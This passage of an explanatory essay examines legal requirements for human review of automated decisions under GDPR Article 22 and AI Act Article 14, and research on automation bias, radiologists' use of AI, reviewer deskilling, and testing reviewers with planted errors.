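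The court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges held that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22, even if someone at the bank formally makes the final one. Otherwise, they reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank, which would have that duty, would lack the information. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

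The court did not specify how often staff must depart from a score before it stops being decisive. Counting disagreements would be a poor test anyway. If software is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrules it 10 times. An employee who overrules it in 10 random cases disagrees just as often but will probably correct none of the errors. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 set a more useful standard: the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must not be a "token gesture".

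In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider revision of the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, had dropped the change to the article's structure. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026) still included a note that would widen the contract exception in practice by allowing an organisation to automate a decision even if a human could also have made it.

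The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February. The existing rules apply in full until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias. The maker must design the system to allow all this, and the organisation using it must assign trained staff with enough authority.

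The duty does not apply yet. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm NautaDutilh, it has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential services. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it has been postponed to 2 August 2028.

The law requires more than the ability to intervene for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover passport gates because they only check whether a traveller is who they claim to be.

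The Sydney passport officers' results show roughly how a second person's check could change the error rates. The officers accepted 14% of wrong photographs. If two officers erred independently, both would accept a wrong photograph about 2% of the time, but if the same faces fooled both, the rate would stay at 14%. The officers also rejected 6% of correct photographs, so requiring both to agree could lose up to 12% of true matches.

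The Act's introductory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allow one of the two required people to be the system's own operator. EU or national law may also drop the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the check disproportionate. Those authorities are probably the most likely to use such systems, and a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest.

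### Overseeing the system without reviewing its cases

It is unclear whether Article 14 allows software to clear mammograms that no human reads, and no court is likely to settle this before the duty applies.

The wording of Article 14 gives some support to oversight of the system as a whole. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which implies that some lawful systems will be fairly autonomous. If a person already had to approve every output, a special rule about confirming face matches would hardly be needed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, also reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present.

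The difficulty is the phrase "in any particular situation". A radiologist who can reverse any result, but never has a reason to open a cleared mammogram, will never reverse a clearance. The power to overrule is only useful if something such as a patient's symptoms, a random re-reading or an alarm brings the right cases to the radiologist's attention.

System-level oversight can therefore probably satisfy Article 14, but only if staff can reopen individual cases and the monitoring can detect the errors that matter. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a single screening site has weak oversight if detecting a doubled miss rate would take years, whatever its written procedures. Vara presents its monitoring as the human oversight the Act requires, according to The Next Web. Whether that monitoring is enough would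 depend on how Vara pools results across sites and how many cleared mammograms radiologists re-read.

### What accuracy leaves out

Even if a classifier makes fewer errors than any available reviewer, there are reasons to want a person involved, and not all of them depend on that person catching more errors.

A classifier's accuracy describes a group. SCHUFA's scores assume that someone will behave like other people with similar characteristics. An applicant may know why that assumption fails in her case, for example because the unpaid debt on her record belongs to another woman with the same name. Telling her that the score is right for 98% of applicants does not address her objection. A human reviewer who listens to her can check the record, and by listening treats her as someone whose account of her own life counts.

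She also needs reasons, because without them she cannot know what to dispute. Someone has to be answerable for the decision too. If an official wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, the claimant can demand that the official justify the accusation, and a superior or a judge can hold the official to account. Software can't owe anyone a justification, so if an agency attributes the accusation to its software, the claimant has nobody to argue with.

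Finally, a person can consider facts that the classifier never received, such as a smoker's cough and weight loss when the software analyzed only the X-ray.

These arguments are strongest when the state accuses someone of wrongdoing, since guilt depends on intent and the accused usually has relevant evidence. They are much weaker for a mammogram, because the woman has no view on whether a faint shadow is a tumour and mostly wants the right answer. A right to contest the result would not help her much either. Unlike someone refused a loan, who knows about the refusal, a woman whose cancer the software missed has a reassuring letter and no reason to object.

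### A reviewer in name only

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output instead of on the people who chose the system. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about overseers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

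Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to reject the plan.

His objection is powerful against relying on a reviewer to spot errors unaided, but less so against the right to be heard, because a claimant who sends in her pay slips has already found the error. The official only has to read them and have the power to act.

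### How far wrong suggestions mislead people

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the first half of Green's claim in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which would have encouraged trust. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming 30% of suggestions are wrong.

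| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Accepting every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly, even though the software was wrong far more often than any product on the market should be. If that group behaved the same way with better software, it would improve on the software only when the software was wrong more than 28% of the time.

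That calculation is a strict measure of the radiologists' performance, because a reader who chooses a neighbouring category may still recall the right women. Five people are also a small group. But the drop from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced is too large for these caveats to explain, and a hospital might be tempted to assign those staff to routine checking.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who saw error-free advice from a chatbot scored 84.9% on six written cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six scored 73.3%. Many followed the wrong advice even though they were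 well aware that AI can be wrong, which is roughly the awareness Article 14 requires.

### When people ignore good advice

Reviewers also err in the other direction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients, varying whether they saw the software's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The software alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the predictions had high confidence and got worse when the predictions had low confidence.

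The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions and their judgment were based on the same X-ray. This is the double counting in Amin and colleagues' model. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the software alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the software.

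The clinical history did improve diagnoses, so the same experiment supports both sides. People contribute when they have information the software lacks, but add little by rereading an image it has already read.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues fits this result. It covered 106 experiments, with 370 comparisons of a human and AI working together against whichever did better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but underperformed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

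A legal duty of human review will therefore tend to help least where the classifier is clearly better than the reviewer. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy among people who were not responsible for real patients, and real screening has given better results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists using software found more cancers than radiologists doing standard double reading, although only the highest-scoring mammograms still had two readers. The trial did not test the software alone, so it cannot show that the radiologists improved on the software's results, but it does show that assisted reading can work well in a carefully organised programme.

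Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that spots bowel growths. In examinations without the software, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, relying on the software every day makes doctors a weaker safeguard when it fails.

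### Making review effective, and what it costs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. An organisation can take several practical steps to meet these conditions, but each reduces the savings from automation.

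A hospital can have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's answer. This prevents the answer from steering their first look, but they must do the whole job by hand, so it saves no time. It also makes them more stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI. Those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. A hospital might use this method on a random share of cases, which would at least show how much the software influences its staff.

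Reviewers also need time. Faas and colleagues asked 12 people, in groups of three, to check how AI had graded student tests. Each had 82 answers and 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for borderline grades or for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make. Reviewing 10,000 decisions a year takes about 42 hours at 15 seconds each, and more than 800 hours at five minutes each. An organisation that cannot spare 800 hours would do better to review fewer cases thoroughly than to rush through all of them.

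A reviewer with the authority to overrule the system can correct its errors but can also introduce new ones. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors. Review then lowers the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 1% of the correct answers. If the software is wrong in one case in 1,000 and the reviewer still catches half of the errors, the limit falls to one correct answer in 2,000, and few people are that restrained. The limit is looser where the errors the reviewer catches are more serious than the ones the reviewer introduces. If they do 20 times as much harm, the reviewer in the second example can wrongly change up to about 1% of correct answers and still reduce total harm.

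Reviewers must also be free in practice to overrule the system. An employee whose manager counts cases closed per hour, or who has to justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it, will learn to agree. Protecting staff from that pressure means accepting slower work and some mistaken overrulings.

None of these measures shows whether a reviewer catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an overseer exists and has attended a course, but the 44 doctors in Pakistan would have met both requirements.

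Planting known errors is a more direct test. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into scans of ordinary bags and then tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital could take old cases known to show cancer, falsely mark them "normal", and mix them into a radiologist's list. Planted errors might also keep reviewers more alert, because people search less carefully when there is rarely anything to find.

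A reviewer who read 50 cases a day, 2% of them planted, would see one planted case a day. After 20 working days, a reviewer who had caught half of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. After 100 days, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%. The planted cases add little work, about one extra case in 50, though someone must make sure that no planted result reaches a patient's record or care. Staff may resent being tested in secret, so the hospital should tell them that some cases contain planted errors, but not which ones. The test can only include kinds of error that the hospital already knows about, so a reviewer who catches every planted error may still miss a new kind.
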